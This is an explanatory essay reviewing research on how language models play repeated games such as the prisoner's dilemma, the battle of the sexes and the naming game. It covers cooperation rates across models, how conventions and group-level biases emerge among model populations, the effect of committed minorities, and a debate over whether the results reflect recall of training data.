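The other game is called "battle of the sexes". A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers wrote a partner that alternated, starting with football, GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 again lost points by ignoring its partner's behaviour. It picked football every time, matched its partner in only half the rounds and earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned each player 85.

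However, GPT-4 had detected the pattern, even though its original choices didn't show it. When the prompt also asked for the partner's next move, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When it only observed the same game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. But it used the prediction only when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method, GPT-4 took turns from round 5.

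The method also helped when 195 people played both games against GPT-4 without knowing what kind of partner they had. When GPT-4 made a prediction first, the players matched more often in the battle of the sexes and the human participants scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the participants' scores did not change significantly. These gains may not come from the prediction itself, because making it also gave GPT-4 a chance to reason before it answered. A control in which the model first reasons about something else, such as its own score so far, would show whether thinking about the partner matters.

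### Newer models

The results in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* are old. The paper first appeared in May 2023, and the published version covers GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two earlier OpenAI models.

The best comparison of newer models is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models on 38 games. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

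| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Claude and Gemini usually cooperated when their partner had cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did. All three rarely cooperated right after a defection. But the figures combine many kinds of opponents, including some that always defected, and it would be foolish to keep cooperating with those. The table therefore can't show how a model would treat a partner who defected only once, or whether these models are as unforgiving as GPT-4 was.

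Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so it seems to have taken the end of the game into account. Claude cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, far above the 10% to 20% typical of people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not apply backward induction here. Claude's cooperation fell from nearly 100% in the first round, but the fall may not have been strategic, since Claude mostly copied its partner's last move and many of its scripted opponents may have been defecting by round 10.

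Some comparisons between models are also unfair because the models faced different opponents. Larger models such as Opus played only against scripted strategies, once each, while most of the smaller ones also played each other. This could account for part of the gap between the smaller Claude models (39% to 40%) and the larger ones (69% to 72%). It can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, since that model defected even against partners that had just cooperated.

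These developers all train on broadly similar text, so such large differences suggest that later training strongly affects how readily a model cooperates. Affonso draws the same conclusion but did not test any base models. Model size may also matter. Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

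It is less clear whether newer models have learned to take turns. Average success at coordination ranged from 62% to 85% across the 25 models, but these figures combine the battle of the sexes with several other games.

### The naming game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model may have learned from its training text which move is right. The naming game makes this less likely, because the options are equally good and players only have to agree on one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the game to test whether a group of models would settle on a shared convention without anyone organizing it.

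In the main experiment, 24 agents, all copies of one model, chose names from a list of ten letters. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed up to five of its most recent interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a game with a single "Player 2" and didn't mention that the partner kept changing or that a group existed.

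A version with only two letters, Q and M, is easier to follow. The probabilities here are the ones the researchers measured for Llama 3.1 70B.

1. Two agents with empty memories meet. Each is about equally likely to choose either letter. Suppose the first chooses Q and the second M, so both lose 50 points.
2. The first agent now remembers that Q failed against M, and it switches to M with a probability of 95.1%. Its next partner has already had a match on M and repeats it with a probability of 99.0%. They will probably match.
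3. After that match, the first agent chooses M almost every time. Any partner who chooses Q will lose points and probably switch to M.

The agents tend to repeat a letter that worked and otherwise copy their partner. Different pairs may start by agreeing on different letters, but a slightly more common letter produces more matches and spreads. Groups of every model except Llama 2 agreed by round 15, with rounds counted relative to group size. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

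### Preferences that appear only in groups

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, though they would have settled on each equally often if the letters were interchangeable. One cause was bias in individual agents. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and the group settled on A.

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 5,000 to 10,000 trials per model and found that, with only Q and M to choose from, none of the four models chose either letter significantly more often on its first move. Yet the groups favoured one of the letters, and Llama 3.1's choices help explain why. Each row of the table describes the same record for both letters, so the last two columns would match if the model treated the letters alike.

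| What the agent remembers about a letter | Chooses it if it is M | Chooses it if it is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| It worked twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| The other letter failed, then this one worked | 100% | 99.6% |
| It worked, then failed | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| It failed, then the other letter failed | 84.8% | 45.1% |

M has an advantage in every row, but it is large only when the record is ambiguous. After one failure with each letter, the agent has little reason to prefer either, yet Llama strongly favours M. Across the eight most likely records of two interactions, Llama chose M 56.3% of the time. A first-move test can't detect this bias because the agent has no record yet.

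Llama's preference for M seems to depend on what is in its memory. With an empty record, the preference is about 0.03 in log-odds. In the last row, it is about 0.96 (the average of the log-odds of choosing M in the two cases, which cancels out the effect of the order). This doesn't fit a fixed prior of the kind that Bigelow and colleagues describe, which would add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the record. After one interaction, the model chose M only 48.7% of the time on average, so it doesn't seem to have a constant preference for M that a larger test would have found.

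A standard mathematical version of the naming game has a similar feature. Each simulated agent keeps a list of names. When an agent hears a new name, it adds it to its list. When it hears a name already on its list, it and the speaker delete all the others. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents in a two-name version have a fixed preference, but it matters only while an agent has both names on its list, because an agent with one name repeats that name. In the version that Flint Ashery and colleagues ran, even this kind of preference quickly led the whole group to the favoured name.

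An invented example shows how the record amplifies a small preference. Suppose 52% of choices in a large group are M, and each agent then chooses whichever letter most of its last five partners chose. The share of M rises to 54%, because combining five choices cancels some of the noise. Repeating this step raises it to 57%, 63%, 73%, 88% and 98%. A researcher would need about 2,500 first moves for the original preference to stand two standard errors from an even split. A preference of 51% would be even harder to detect, but it would delay agreement by only about one step.

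According to *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), language models tend to choose the majority option in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. In groups that mixed models from the same family, the stronger model's preferred name took over.

In a small group, chance can outweigh such a preference. Among 24 agents choosing at random, the share of M typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points, five times the preference in the example. A preference that affected only the first move would therefore decide few games. It has more influence if it also affects later moves whenever an agent's record is ambiguous. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) reports that larger populations reduce random drift, so a preference that decides only some games in a small group may decide nearly all of them in a large one.

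These biases don't seem to require instruction tuning. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. It slightly preferred Q on its first move, so they searched for two random character strings that it chose about equally often. By the second interaction, it strongly favoured one of them.

The researchers conclude that developers should test models for bias in groups as well as individually. That seems sensible, but the experiment used letters and random strings, which have no social meaning. It did not test whether a group whose members show no bias individually could develop one about, for example, gender or which refusals deserve a bad reputation.

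### Committed minorities

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always chose the other letter, and measured how many it took to change the convention. Mathematical models had predicted a threshold between 10% and 40% of the group, and an experiment with people had supported 25%.

The thresholds for language models varied far more. They were always lower when the group had settled on the letter that won less often in groups that started from scratch.

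- In Llama 3 70B, 2% was enough. These groups had 48 agents, so that is a single committed agent.
- Llama 3.1 70B needed no committed agents to abandon its weaker letter. The group switched to the stronger one by itself.
- In Llama 2 70B, the figure was as high as 67%, which is no longer a minority.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell between the extremes of 2% and 67%.

The figure for Llama 3 isn't fully comparable with the others. Its agents remembered three interactions instead of five, so each failure made up a larger share of their memory. The other models also had 30 rounds in which to change, while Llama 3 had a different time limit. A test with equal memory and time would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

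Llama 3.1's behaviour suggests how so few committed agents can change a group. After one match on Q and one failure against M, it switched to M 93.6% of the time. A longer record of matches should make an agent more cautious, but an agent that switches this easily can spread the new letter to others that never met a committed agent. The spontaneous switch is also an unusually clear case of a model's prior overriding its prompt, because the group returned to the model's preferred letter even though every agent's record consisted entirely of successes with the weaker one.

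### Recall or convention

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first is that the simulation's memory rule makes the model's choice of a previously matched name trivial. They argue that the code reduces an agent's list to the matched name after a success, which automatically makes another match on that name more likely.

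In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and argue that it can't explain their main findings. The rule explains why two agents who have matched stick to their letter, but not how pairs with different letters end up agreeing. It also treats all letters alike, so it can't favour M over Q.

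The second point is more convincing than the first, because in the mathematical version the same simple rule is enough to produce agreement across a whole group. The original paper may contain a better answer to the objection. In the records used to measure Llama 3.1's choices, earlier failures stay visible after a match and both letters stay available. The model still repeated a successful letter about 99% of the time, so it would probably do so without help from the code.

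In a later experiment, reported in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the model's answer helps determine whether an agent's list changes. The agent reads its list and the proposed word, then answers yes or no. If the word is on the list but the model answers no, the list stays unchanged. Code still carries out the update, so running the game with a complete, unedited history would address the objection more directly.

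Barrie and Törnberg's second objection is that the models may be repeating what they have read. Researchers have published a great deal about coordination games, including how they usually end. To test this objection, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked whether they resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would agree.

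The last question implies that the game will converge, which partly gives away the answer. More importantly, a model may recognize a game and still not play accordingly. GPT-4, for example, could predict an alternating partner's choices but kept choosing football.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were playing against one person or a population, and every model answered one person. The models therefore couldn't have been deliberately steering a population towards a known outcome. The researchers argue that the group might never have agreed if each agent had followed its own advice and kept to its first successful letter.

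The reply also points out that committed minorities could overturn a convention, whereas a model reciting the standard strategy would have kept to it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because copying recent partners is also a familiar strategy in coordination games, and agents that follow it will switch if they meet enough committed agents. Researchers had also published experiments on committed minorities before these models existed.

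The group preferences are much harder to explain as recall. No textbook predicts that groups of one model will favor M over Q, that another model will need a majority to change its convention, or that Llama 3.1 will abandon a successful letter. These differences could still come from training, for example from how often certain letters appear together, but not from published results about conventions.

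Recall therefore remains a plausible source of the individual strategy of repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure. A model could have learned this strategy from papers on game theory or from ordinary accounts of people trying to agree, and either way it would be a prior about how to coordinate. Agents that follow such a strategy can reach agreement across the group without any of them knowing that they will. Barrie and Törnberg note that prior knowledge can affect people in a similar way, since economics students reach the predicted outcome of coordination games more often than others do.

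They suggest testing models on a completely new game, and doubt that unusual symbols would stop models from recognizing the old one. But models could still apply general knowledge about coordination to a new game. They also mention controlling the training text, which would be the clearest test. Researchers could pretrain two models, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without papers, lessons and discussions about coordination games and conventions. Tice and colleagues did something similar when they removed most discussion of AI from a pretraining corpus.

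Both models would then play the naming game with unedited histories. If the filtered model repeated successful letters and its groups agreed about as quickly as the unfiltered model's, then models would not need to recall the research literature to reach agreement. If the filtered model failed but did well on other tasks that require learning from a record, Barrie and Törnberg's explanation would become much more likely. Both models would need to be large enough to follow the game, because if both failed, the result would not show whether recall matters.
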